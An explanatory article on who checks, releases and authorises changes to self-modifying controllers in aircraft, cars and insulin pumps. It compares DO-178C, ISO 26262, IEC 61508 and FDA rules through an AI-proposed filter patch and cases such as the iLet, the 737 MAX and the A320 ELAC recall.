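# Who approves changes to self-modifying controllers in safety-critical hardware

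## Controllers, safety standards and what it means to sign off

A controller is software, together with the computer it runs on, that reads sensors and commands a physical device such as a pump, a brake or the moving surfaces on an aircraft's wings and tail. For decades, engineers wrote and tested this software before shipping it, and it stayed the same until they released a new version. Some controllers now change in other ways. A controller's own learning routine adjusts it from data, or an outside AI system studies records from machines in service and proposes new code. The term self-modifying controller covers both cases, whether the change is to the parameters, the model or the code.

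A bad change to a controller can kill people, so aviation, the car industry and medicine all have rules about who may approve changes and on what evidence. Controllers are easily disrupted, which helps explain these rules.

### A feedback loop and its filter

In an automated insulin pump, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes. The software compares each reading with a target, say 110 milligrams per decilitre, calculates how much insulin would close the gap, and commands the pump to deliver it. The insulin lowers the glucose, the sensor measures the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this feedback because the result of each command becomes an input to the next.

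Feedback can amplify errors as well as remove them. Suppose each correction removes a fraction g of the current error, so the next error is (1 − g) times the last. With g = 0.5, the error halves every cycle. With g = 1.5, the controller overshoots the target and ends up half as far away on the other side, and the swings die out. With g = 2.1, each swing is a tenth larger than the one before, and the loop is unstable. Delay makes this worse. If each correction uses a reading one cycle old, the swings start to grow once g passes 1 instead of 2. Insulin adds a long delay because each dose keeps acting for hours. A controller that keeps dosing against a high reading before the last dose has worked will push glucose dangerously low.

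Sensors are also noisy. Readings jump about when nothing real has changed, so most controllers pass them through a filter first. A common filter computes

new estimate = old estimate + a × (new reading − old estimate)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. A small a gives a smooth estimate that lags behind events. With a = 0.2 the estimate needs 11 readings to register 90 per cent of a sudden real change, and with a = 0.5 it needs 4. If readings come every five minutes, that is 55 minutes against 20, a large gain for someone whose glucose is falling.

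Raising a from 0.2 to 0.5 also lets more noise through the filter. Random jitter comes through at about 58 per cent of its original size, up from about 33 per cent, and a vibration that reverses with every reading comes through three times as strong as before. On an aircraft, whose structure flexes in flight, the vibration can matter more than the jitter. If the controller's own commands feed the vibration, the tripling may be enough to make swings grow that would otherwise die out. A quicker filter also cuts delay, which helps stability, so whether the change steadies or unsettles the loop depends on the rest of the machine, and nobody can tell which from the changed line alone.

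### Three sets of rules

DO-178C is the main standard for software aboard aircraft. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed it in 2011. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series back to 1982. The standard lists objectives for planning, writing, verifying and tracking software, and the evidence needed to show that a developer has met them. It is not law, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the airworthiness regulations. The circular is for companies seeking approval of aircraft, engines, propellers or their equipment, and for the developers of those products. A company that chooses this route must follow it in every applicable respect. *AMC 20-115D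 Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, gives applicants in Europe the same choice, provided that an alternative is equally safe and EASA approves it.

DO-178C grades software from A to E by the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft. The previous edition used the same letters, which the software vendor AdaCore explains in its guide *What is DO-178B?*. At level A, a fault could prevent continued safe flight and landing. At level B it could seriously injure or kill a few occupants, at level C it could cause discomfort and perhaps injuries, and at level D it could cause some inconvenience. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet. The grade comes from a separate safety assessment of the whole system, and Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies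 heavily on that assessment and on the system's requirements. Software can therefore meet every objective and still do harm if the requirements are wrong.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in the electrical and electronic systems of series-production road vehicles, apart from mopeds. It has no legal force of its own, though a manufacturer would be unwise to ignore it. In the European Union, a national authority must grant type approval before a vehicle model reaches the market. Authorities and testing organisations use such standards to judge whether a design reflects the "state of the art", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards and need no approval before sale.

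The standard grades hazards by Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (least stringent) to D. The grade depends on three estimates: how severe the injuries would be (S1 to S3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter (E1 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). In effect, the grade is set by the sum of the three numbers: 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018) applied the method for the US road safety agency in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*. Losing control of the car's speed while braking hard in heavy traffic scored S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. An unintended swerve during emergency braking at high speed had the same severity and controllability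 scores, but that situation is rarer (E2), so it was graded B. The analysts never agreed on how well drivers could control a car that accelerated by itself, so the grades depend partly on judgement.

The third regime does have the force of law, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices under a federal statute that binds every company selling them in the country. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration, reports of harm and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls for their type, such as performance standards or particular test data. Class III devices sustain life or pose risks that lesser controls cannot adequately contain, and they need premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most class II devices that need review take a shorter path,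 the 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale.

These grades cannot be converted into one another. A DO-178C level depends on the worst outcome. An ASIL also depends on how often the danger arises and whether the driver can recover, so a hazard that could kill may still get a low grade. An FDA class reflects how much regulation the agency thinks is needed for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, which is why software that doses insulin is in the middle class even though an overdose could kill. New types of device start in class III by default. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) explains that the agency moved this type down at the request of a manufacturer, Tandem Diabetes Care, because the agency judged that special controls, including clinical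 data, software validation and a safe way of updating the software, would be enough.

### A product that stays as it was

All three regimes developed around products that are finished when they leave the factory. For medical devices, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) states that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to remain largely unchanged in use, and generally requires a further submission when a change is needed.

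In aviation, the FAA certifies a type design, and for software at levels A to C, the source code is part of the data that define that design. Editing the code therefore changes what the FAA approved. The FAA also expects safeguards against accidentally switching on the software-loading function during flight.

In ISO 26262, a baseline is the approved version from which any change starts. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2025), a presentation by the vehicle-engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, points out that the standard was written for self-contained systems, such as the brakes or the steering. Carmakers have since been moving those functions into a few central computers, and the firm questions whether the self-contained system is still the right unit of analysis.

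The premise makes sense because a test provides evidence only about the version tested. If a factory builds a hundred thousand identical controllers, evidence about one is evidence about all of them, and after an accident the investigators know which software to examine. Once somebody changes the code, the old evidence describes a different product, and somebody has to work out how much of it still holds. None of the regimes forbids change, but each treats a change as an event, with a baseline before it and a newly approved version after it, though their procedures differ considerably. This approach suits software that changes a few times a year much better than software that could change every night.

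### Four acts behind one word

Taking a change from an idea to a running machine involves four separate acts: writing, checking, releasing and authorising. Engineers talk of "signing off" a change as if that were a single act. A sign-off is a recorded decision by a named person or body that a version may go forward, and whoever makes the decision answers for it.

A change to an insulin controller shows how these tasks differ. In 2025 Insulet, the maker of the Omnipod 5 pump, wanted to lower the minimum glucose target users could choose from 110 to 100 milligrams per decilitre and change one of the alerts. Writing the change meant producing the new code.

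Verification establishes that the software meets its requirements, and validation establishes that the requirements and the finished product serve the intended use safely. Insulet did both. It also ran a simulated clinical trial, comparing the results at the new target with real patients' results at the old one. The new version met the acceptance criteria, the pass marks a maker sets before the test. In much safety work, checking must also be independent, meaning that the person who checks a piece of work must not be the person who produced it.

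Release is the manufacturer's decision to ship. Authorisation is permission from a regulator, or from someone acting for it, to put the version into use. Insulet's authorisation was a letter from the FDA (2025), which Joshua Balsam, a branch chief, signed on 3 December, 176 days after the agency received the application. The FDA noted in it that manufacturers must review and approve changes to a device's design whether or not the agency must also review them. It added that it had found the new version substantially equivalent to the old, but had not found that the device met the law's other requirements, for which Insulet remained responsible.

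People who use "approval" for every kind of sign-off tend to assume a signature covers more than it does. A colleague who approves a code change has usually confirmed that the code does what its description says. Installing that code in fifty thousand pumps is a separate decision, which the colleague probably has no power to make.

### The twelve-line patch

Now suppose that an AI coding agent, rather than a human, wrote the change. Such an agent can read code, edit it and run tests with little supervision. It finds from field data that the controllers respond late, traces the delay to a sensor filter and proposes a twelve-line patch. The patch raises a from 0.2 to 0.5 and adjusts the code around it, so that the controller reacts sooner. The existing tests pass. The agent's explanation is clear, and it is correct about what it covers.

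The first example applies this hypothetical patch to a flight control computer, where the filter smooths a measurement of how fast the aircraft's nose is rising or falling. With less smoothing, the computer detects a gust earlier, but it may also start moving the control surfaces in response to the flexing of the airframe. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls as an example of level A software.

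In a brake controller, the filter smooths the speed of each wheel. When a wheel starts to skid, the antilock function opens a valve and lets the brake pressure fall until the tyre grips again. Becker and colleagues identified a failure in which the pressure keeps falling after the grip has returned, so the car brakes too little. A faster filter should help because it registers the returning grip sooner, but a noisier one could make a rough patch of road register as a skid and cause the controller to release a brake that was working. Becker and colleagues rated both insufficient and unintended deceleration ASIL D.

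In the insulin pump, the filter smooths glucose readings. The patch would make the pump cut delivery sooner when glucose drops, but also make it more likely to give extra insulin in response to a stray high reading. The FDA's product database lists both the controller software and the pump it controls as class II.

The same twelve-line patch could save or take a life in any of the three machines, and the rules that govern whether it may run were written for other circumstances. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, write that aircraft certification "assumes human-designed systems with good intentions". The drafters of the vehicle and device rules presumably assumed the same. Here software wrote the patch, whether or not the rules provide for that. For each machine, who checks the patch, who releases it and who authorises it, and may software do any of these things too?

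## Four ways in which a controller can be modified by software

The twelve-line patch, an example of proposed code, is one of four kinds of change that could make the filter quicker. With self-adjustment, the controller could raise the setting a from 0.2 to 0.5 by itself, within limits that its designers chose. If a learned model did the filtering, retraining could make it react sooner. With run-time code, an AI system could write a new filter and load it while the machine was running. The pump, car or aircraft might behave identically in all four cases, but the person asked to approve the change would have different things to examine, and sometimes nothing to examine at all.

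| Kind | What changes | How often | Can someone inspect the new version first? | Do all units stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-adjustment | A few parameters, within set bounds | Continually, in use | The rule and bounds, yes; the values, no | No |
| Retraining | The weights of a learned model | At each release, or continually if the machine retrains itself | Yes if the maker retrains it, though weights are easier to test than to read | Yes if the maker retrains it; no if each machine does |
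| Proposed code | Source code | At each release | Yes, line by line | Yes, once all have installed it |
| Run-time code | Source code, loaded during operation | Whenever the system finds a need | Rarely by a person; automatic tests may run | Not if each machine writes its own |

### How each kind works

In self-adjustment, a fixed algorithm changes some of the controller's numbers. A designer might let a program move a between 0.1 and 0.6, lowering it when the readings are noisy and raising it when they are steady. Nobody sees each value before it takes effect, but an engineer can read the rule and test the controller across the whole range. Testing each value separately is not enough, because the adjustment adds a second feedback loop around the first, and a controller that is stable at every fixed value of a can still become unstable while a is changing. Adaptive flight control has the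 same problem.

The bounds also limit which problems the tuning program can correct. A filter with one setting, a, can trade delay against noise, but no value of a will make it block one particular vibration and let everything else through. If the aircraft needs that, tuning cannot provide it. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) calls this condition saturation and points out that performance then declines silently. The program can only choose among settings and cannot check whether the filter is the right type.

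Retraining replaces the weights of a learned model, the often millions of numbers that determine its output. The maker can do this away from the machine. Tan writes that in the leading self-driving programmes, each car runs a frozen model while the company collects records from the fleet, retrains and tests the model in simulation, and then sends out a new version. Engineers call such a system locked because it changes only at a release. A continuously learning system changes automatically in use. The FDA also distinguishes automatic changes from those people make manually.

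A retrained model exists as a file, so a maker can store it, test it and compare it with the baseline, but its weights are hard to interpret. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve after deployment, that an update can raise overall performance while erasing a rarely used behaviour that is critical for safety. They know of no humanoid system that explicitly guards against this. A retrained glucose filter might respond sooner to falling glucose but no longer respond correctly to a sensor fault that rarely appeared in the new data. A reviewer could not detect this loss by inspecting the weights.

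With proposed code, as in the twelve-line patch, an AI system writes source code away from the machine, and the maker tests it and decides whether to ship it. A reviewer can compare the new code with the baseline line by line. However quickly the AI system wrote the code, it can wait for review, because it doesn't affect any pump or aircraft until somebody releases the new version.

*Toward architecting self-coding information systems* (Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) defines a self-coding system as one that meets its requirements by generating the source code of at least one of its subsystems and using that code at run time. It cites an experiment in which a system received data in an unknown format, had a language model write a converter, and then compiled, deployed, tested and used the converter while running. The appeal of this approach is speed, most of which would be lost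 if a person had to read the code before it was used.

Falcão and colleagues, writing about information systems, acknowledge that solutions of this sort often work but are often not fully reliable. This is a more serious problem for an insulin pump, which cannot take back a dose, than for an office system, which can usually redo a bad conversion.

### Autonomy as authority to revise

Tan ranks systems by what the software has permission to change rather than by how sophisticated it is. Tan also separates two questions that people often confuse: who makes a decision while the system runs (occupancy), and who may change how that decision is made (revision authority). For example, a neural network can make every steering decision in a car without having any authority to alter itself.

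Tan's ladder of revision authority has three rungs. A self-tuning system adjusts parameters inside a fixed program, a self-rewriting system replaces the program behind fixed interfaces, and a self-architecting system redesigns the interfaces as well. Self-rewriting is weak when a person or a schedule starts the rewrite and strong when the AI detects the need for it. Tan calls a strong self-rewriting system "AI-native" only if it meets four more conditions. The AI must control whether code, a model or something else makes each decision, every revision must pass a verification procedure, the system must keep a verified fallback that uses no AI, and people must own the system's purpose, its objectives and the rules it may never break.

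The agent that wrote the twelve-line patch detected the delay without being asked, which is the harder part of strong self-rewriting. It still cannot install the patch, because Tan's scheme separates producing a candidate from admitting it to a machine, and the agent controls only the first step. This separation is the most useful part of the scheme for safety-critical hardware, because it lets a manufacturer give software a great deal of freedom to propose changes without letting it release any.

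Two other parts of Tan's paper apply less well to safety-critical hardware. Tan puts retraining and simple tuning at the same level because both change parameters, but an approver who can test one number across its range cannot do the same for a million weights. Tan also argues that a system with a verified fallback can do no worse than the fallback, provided that the switch back is bounded and reversible. This is often true of his examples, which are databases, caches and schedulers. But if a new filter makes an insulin pump overdose its wearer, returning to the old filter does not remove the excess insulin from the body.

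### The iLet, which adapts to its wearer

The iLet, an insulin pump system from the American company Beta Bionics, needs only the wearer's body weight to start. Every five minutes it takes a glucose reading and calculates a dose. It uses three algorithms that run in parallel and adapt to the wearer, one each for background insulin, corrections and meals. When the FDA (2023) cleared the dosing software, the published summary described this adaptation as "lifelong adaptive learning".

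The iLet insulin pump is a case of self-adjustment, not retraining. It adapts to the wearer's data within limits that those data do not change. The background rate cannot exceed 11.5 units an hour, and a single automatic correction based on the sensor cannot exceed 3 units. Two wearers' pumps with the same software version will soon dose differently, as the designers intended.

The evidence for the iLet came from a randomised trial. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) compares 219 people who used the device for 13 weeks with 107 who kept their usual insulin treatment and used a continuous glucose monitor. Participants were 6 to 79 years old and attended 16 US centres. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the preceding months. It fell from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent with the iLet and stayed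 at 7.7 per cent in the other group, an adjusted difference of half a percentage point. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, a meta-analysis of four 13-week trials, reports reductions of about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points.

The safety results were less conclusive. The two groups spent about the same amount of time at dangerously low glucose (below 54 milligrams per decilitre). Severe hypoglycaemia, in which the person needs someone else's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 participant-years with the iLet and 10.8 times without it. That is roughly ten events against three over the 13 weeks, and chance could easily produce such a difference in rates (P = 0.39). The trial was too small to show whether the iLet raises or lowers this risk.

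Russell and colleagues tested a rule for adapting. By the end, each wearer's pump presumably had a different set of numbers, and nobody had approved any of these sets individually. The adaptation also did not depend on a predetermined change control plan, the FDA's way of authorising listed future changes in advance. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2023) for a later clearance of the same software records that it had no such plan.

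Changing the iLet's dosing rule itself did require clearance. *Beta Bionics wins FDA clearance for 3D Intelligence algorithm* (secwatch.observer, 2026), a summary of a company filing from 3 December 2026, reports that the FDA has cleared a new dosing algorithm that builds on data from more than 40,000 users. Wearers can choose the original behaviour, a version with enhanced learning, or one that gives more protection against low glucose. The iLet therefore changes in two ways, and a regulator reviews each change only when it alters the rule itself.

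The route with more review is not always the safer one. In March 2026, Beta Bionics took corrective action on two released versions of its pump software. With one type of glucose sensor, a delayed reading could make the pump stop using sensor readings to set doses. It would then correct high or low glucose only if the wearer entered readings by hand. The FDA listed the cause as "software change control".

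### A calibration file

Many controllers read some of their parameters from a separate calibration file, which lets a carmaker adapt one brake program to several models. If the value of a is in that file, someone can change it from 0.2 to 0.5 without changing any code. The brakes then behave just as they would with the patch, including the extra noise.

Tan treats the line between parameters and code as a convention that designers choose. A threshold counts as a parameter if it is in a configuration file and as code if it is compiled into the program. A program can read a table of rules as data even if the table holds most of the controller's logic. An approval rule that covered only code would therefore encourage developers to move whatever they wanted to change into a file.

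A change is better classified by how it reaches the controller. If an engineer or an AI system edits the controller's file and the maker ships it to every car, there is a fixed version to inspect, and the edit belongs in the proposed code category. If the controller rewrites its own file on the road, the change is self-adjustment.

### A robot with gated releases

*RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged inspection robot under the heading of "recursive self-improvement", though the changes are much more conservative than that term suggests. RegenHarness is the software layer that decides which of the robot's skills to use, checks whether each step worked, and chooses what to do after a failure. Only its configuration changes: task templates, preferences among skills, recovery policies and rules about what information each component receives. The models' weights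 do not change online, and the system has no authority over the motor controls, collision guards or emergency stops.

Software uses records of past missions to generate a candidate configuration, with a manifest that identifies the part affected, the records that prompted the change, the intended effect and the version to return to if it fails. The candidate then goes through a fixed set of regression checks, including cases with out-of-date evidence, duplicate requests and interrupted runs. It replaces the old configuration only if it preserves the safety rules, does no worse on the designated checks, improves on a measure chosen beforehand and receives release authorisation. A mission already under way keeps the version it started with. The software that proposes revisions cannot loosen the tests its revisions must pass.

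By the criteria in the table, this is close to proposed code, even though the revision may not change any code, because there is a version that someone can inspect and it takes effect only between missions. The protocol from Wang and colleagues does not specify whether a person or a program authorises the release, which would be the main question for a more dangerous machine. It also does not specify whether a fleet would share one configuration or each robot would develop its own.

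In one mission, the robot walked 17.6 metres to a storage area on a spoken command, photographed boxes blocking a passage, sent a report and walked back, all in 260 seconds. The paper describes how to compare a frozen configuration with a revised one but gives no results, so it offers no evidence yet about the effect of revisions.

### What an approver approves

A humanoid robot acts many times a second, but one that can revise itself does so over hours or months. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that approval should apply to updates rather than individual actions. They add that existing robot-safety standards are written for behaviour that is fixed and certified before deployment, and offer no clear way to recertify a machine as it evolves. There is also no agreed method of auditing an update afterwards, and no agreement on who is responsible for the harm it does. Nguyen and colleagues list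 the manufacturer, the operator and the "evolution mechanism itself" as candidates, but the mechanism cannot approve changes in the sense meant here because it cannot be held accountable for a decision.

An approver can sensibly review each update when the change is proposed code, a model that the maker retrains or a RegenHarness configuration. Reviewing each update is impractical for self-adjustment, because 40,000 iLet wearers would produce 40,000 updates a day even if each device changed its numbers only once a day. The approver has to judge the rule and its bounds instead, as the FDA did. Code generated at run time does not exist when the approver signs, and nobody can test everything the generator might write. An approver could judge only the generator, the automatic tests and any limits placed on the resulting code.

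### What IEC 61508 recommends

IEC 61508, a long-established international standard, addresses software that changes during operation. It is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. Part 3, on software, lists design techniques and gives a recommendation for each level.

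The second edition, published in 2010, has separate entries for "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and "dynamic reconfiguration". It makes no recommendation for or against either technique at SIL 1 and marks both "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer may still use either one, but must explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. A third edition has been in preparation for years, so a developer should confirm which edition the assessor applies.

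Both entries are narrower than they sound. AI fault correction means using AI to predict or correct faults while the system is operating. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving functions onto the remaining hardware after part of it fails. Run-time code is similar enough that an assessor would probably raise the same objections. Bounded adjustment like the iLet's fits neither description well. The twelve-line patch doesn't fit either one, because the AI does its work before release and the controller then runs fixed code. A manufacturer could therefore follow both recommendations fully and still ship a patch written by AI.

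## How changes to aircraft software are approved under DO-178C

DO-178C lists objectives and lets a developer use any method that produces the required evidence, whereas IEC 61508 rates design techniques. One objective is that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, which describe the software in enough detail for a programmer to write it. Another is that tests cover those requirements. The number of objectives rises with the software level.

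| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists the total objectives for levels A to D. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives the same totals and also counts the objectives that require independence. Other published counts of these are three lower at each level (30, 18, 5 and 2), possibly because they leave out three objectives about dealing with the authority. EASA expects an applicant to satisfy every objective for the level, so good test results can't make up for a missing review.

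Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for twelve more, so it mainly adds a second person's judgement. At levels C and D, independence applies to the process rather than the code, so the author of level C code may also review it.

One of the two extra objectives at level A requires tests to show that every condition in every decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Suppose the patch uses the quicker filter only if the reading is valid, the aircraft is airborne and the flaps are up. Those three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough.

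### The people who sign

The company seeking approval, called the applicant, answers to the authority even if a supplier wrote the software. At the applicant or its supplier, developers write the requirements and the code, and independent verifiers review and test them. A quality assurance engineer checks that everybody followed the agreed plans and can insist on corrections, but does not have to judge whether a filter is good. An engineer from the FAA or EASA reviews the plans and may later examine samples of the code and test results.

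Neither authority has enough engineers to examine everything, so both delegate. The FAA can appoint an individual, called a designated engineering representative, to decide on its behalf whether particular data comply with the regulations. It can also authorise a company to have a unit of its own employees make these decisions. In both arrangements, the person who signs for the FAA may be employed by the company whose work is being examined.

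EASA instead approves a company as a design organisation and grants it privileges, including approving some changes itself. Engineers in the company who are separate from the designers check that a design complies and sign to confirm it. American regulators rely on those signatures too. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) allows an airline that needs instructions from the manufacturer to use a method approved by the FAA, EASA or Airbus's own design organisation. If Airbus approves the method, an authorised person in its design organisation must sign it.

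### Major and minor changes

The class of a change, minor or major, determines who must authorise it. Under the FAA's regulations, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The European definition is nearly the same.

In the United States, a manufacturer can approve a minor change under a procedure the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any supporting data. For a major change, it must first show the FAA, or a designee with the right authority, that the altered design complies. In Europe, a design organisation with the relevant privilege approves its own minor changes. EASA approves major changes, except certain kinds that it has agreed to let experienced organisations approve.

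These definitions suit physical parts better than software, because code has no weight. EASA's guidance therefore adds a test for software whose failure could have a major, hazardous or catastrophic effect. A change to the executable code at level A or B is major unless it only varies a parameter within a range that the applicant verified for the previous version.

The twelve-line patch to the sensor filter changes executable code as well as the value of a, so at level A it is a major change. If a were in a calibration file, and the original tests had covered every value from 0.1 to 0.6, changing it from 0.2 to 0.5 could be minor under the exception. This treatment of calibration files is sensible because it depends on the existing evidence, but it works only if the earlier tests included the flexing of the airframe.

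The company usually proposes the class of a change and has a commercial reason to prefer "minor". The safeguard is a document called a software change impact analysis.

### What an impact analysis contains

A change impact analysis traces everything that a change could affect. It helps classify the change and determines which old evidence the developer must replace. FAA Order 8110.49, issued in 2003 and since revised, lists about ten subjects for the analysis to cover. They include the requirements and tests linked to the changed code, spare memory and processing time, data and control flow, inputs and outputs, development tools, the partitions that keep one program from disturbing another, and any effect on scheduled maintenance. The list also includes operational characteristics, such as filters and gains.

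For the patch, the data flow is probably the hardest part. Other functions may use the same filtered measurement. For example, a monitor may compare the measurements from two computers and disconnect one if they differ by more than a fixed amount. That limit may have suited the smooth signal, but with a noisier one the monitor could disconnect a healthy computer, even though its own code hasn't changed. An AI agent that had read only the filter and its tests could explain the patch very well and still miss this problem.

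### The patch in a level A flight computer

Job titles vary between companies, but a major change to a flight control computer needs roughly these signatures.

| Step | Who signs | What the signature covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept the proposal | Chair of the change control board | The problem is real and worth solving |
| 2. Change the requirements | Systems engineer | The aircraft should have a quicker filter |
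| 3. Reassess the hazards | Safety engineer | The new behaviour is acceptably safe |
| 4. Write the code | Software developer | These twelve lines implement the new requirement |
| 5. Review the code | Independent verifier | The lines comply with the requirement and the coding standard |
| 6. Test | Independent verifier | The tests cover the requirement and the code, and they pass |
| 7. Check the process | Quality assurance engineer | The team followed its plans and the records are complete |
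| 8. Release | The applicant's responsible manager | The company will ship this version |
| 9. Find compliance | Designee, or compliance engineer in Europe | The data meet the regulations |
| 10. Authorise | FAA or EASA, or a delegate if the scope allows | The changed design may enter service |
| 11. Install | The airline's certifying mechanic | This aircraft has the approved version |

The agent has already written the code for the fourth step when it delivers its patch at the first, but the requirements must come before the code. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that every element of the source code must trace back to a requirement. Code without one is "extraneous", and the authority can object to it even if it works.

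The agent's test results are also somewhat suspect. At level A, the low-level requirement for this filter would probably fix a at 0.2, and a test of that requirement should fail when a changes to 0.5. The existing tests all passed, so either the requirement is looser than one would expect or the tests have a gap, and the verifier has to find out which.

The safety engineer at step 3 has the most difficult question, which is whether the patch would make the control surfaces reinforce vibrations in the airframe. If the computer reads the sensor 50 times a second, the patch cuts the time the filter takes to register 90 per cent of a sudden change, from about 0.22 seconds to 0.08. But airliner structures flex at a few cycles a second, and the filter would now pass a vibration of five cycles a second at about 75 per cent of its size, up from 34 per cent. The answer depends on the airframe, so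 the engineer would need a structural model, and probably ground and flight tests, before signing.

Writing the code is one of eleven steps, and for a patch this short it probably never took much of the total time. An AI agent that writes the patch in a minute saves little time unless it can also help produce the evidence for the other steps.

### The 737 MAX

An impact analysis helps only if somebody repeats it after every design change, including changes made before the first approval. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS so that it would handle like earlier 737s when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the first design, it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if the angle of the wing and the load on the aircraft were both high. In 2016, after flight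 tests, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the load condition. After these changes, a single faulty angle sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people. In its 2019 report on the first crash, Indonesia's accident investigation agency found that one sensor had read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control.

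Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a hazard grade two levels below catastrophic and unrelated to the term "major change". The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a failed sensor, which would have set off several other warnings at the same time. If the function had been rated catastrophic, it could not have depended on one sensor.

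The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in 2019 that Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS evolved. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about MCAS's increased authority, but key certification engineers told investigators that they did not. People at the FAA were therefore approving a version of MCAS that differed from the one they had in mind.

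Delegation, which lets a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA, made this worse. A US House of Representatives committee, whose inquiry ended in 2020, cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress changed the law to require manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must also check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates certain findings on critical systems.

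DO-178C could not have prevented the crashes by itself, because MCAS did what its requirements specified. The failure was at the equivalent of steps 2 and 3 in the table, where somebody should have assessed how the larger movement would affect the whole aircraft. The twelve-line patch poses the same danger. Its change from 0.2 to 0.5 looks as minor as MCAS's change from 0.6 to 2.5, and a verifier who checks only whether the code matches the new number will approve it.

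### The withdrawn A320 software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. According to a notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, the drop lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft.

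The suspected cause was a recent software version, L104. Airbus told airlines that the computer's hardware was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104, as quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. EASA also attributes the vulnerability to a software update. L104 was meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

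A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory or processor, and software can make the computer more sensitive to such errors. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains the usual defences. Several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that disagrees, and programmers can add protection in the software. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, worked on the A380's landing gear software, which kept three copies of every critical value so that it could detect and repair a corrupted one. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that had too little protection in the software.

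The authorities acted before anyone had proved the cause. In its preliminary report of January 2026, the NTSB wrote that Airbus had identified the software design as a possible contributing factor. The investigation was still open in May, and in July EASA still called the computer's malfunction a possible factor.

On 28 November 2025, Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) instructed airlines to remove the version. The same day, EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required the removal before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA warned that, in the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* counts more than 6,000 aircraft in the recall. The FAA estimated that about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft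 might need the work, at three hours of labour each. *Single event upset*, from the Belgian solar-weather centre SIDC, reports that fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still grounded by 1 December.

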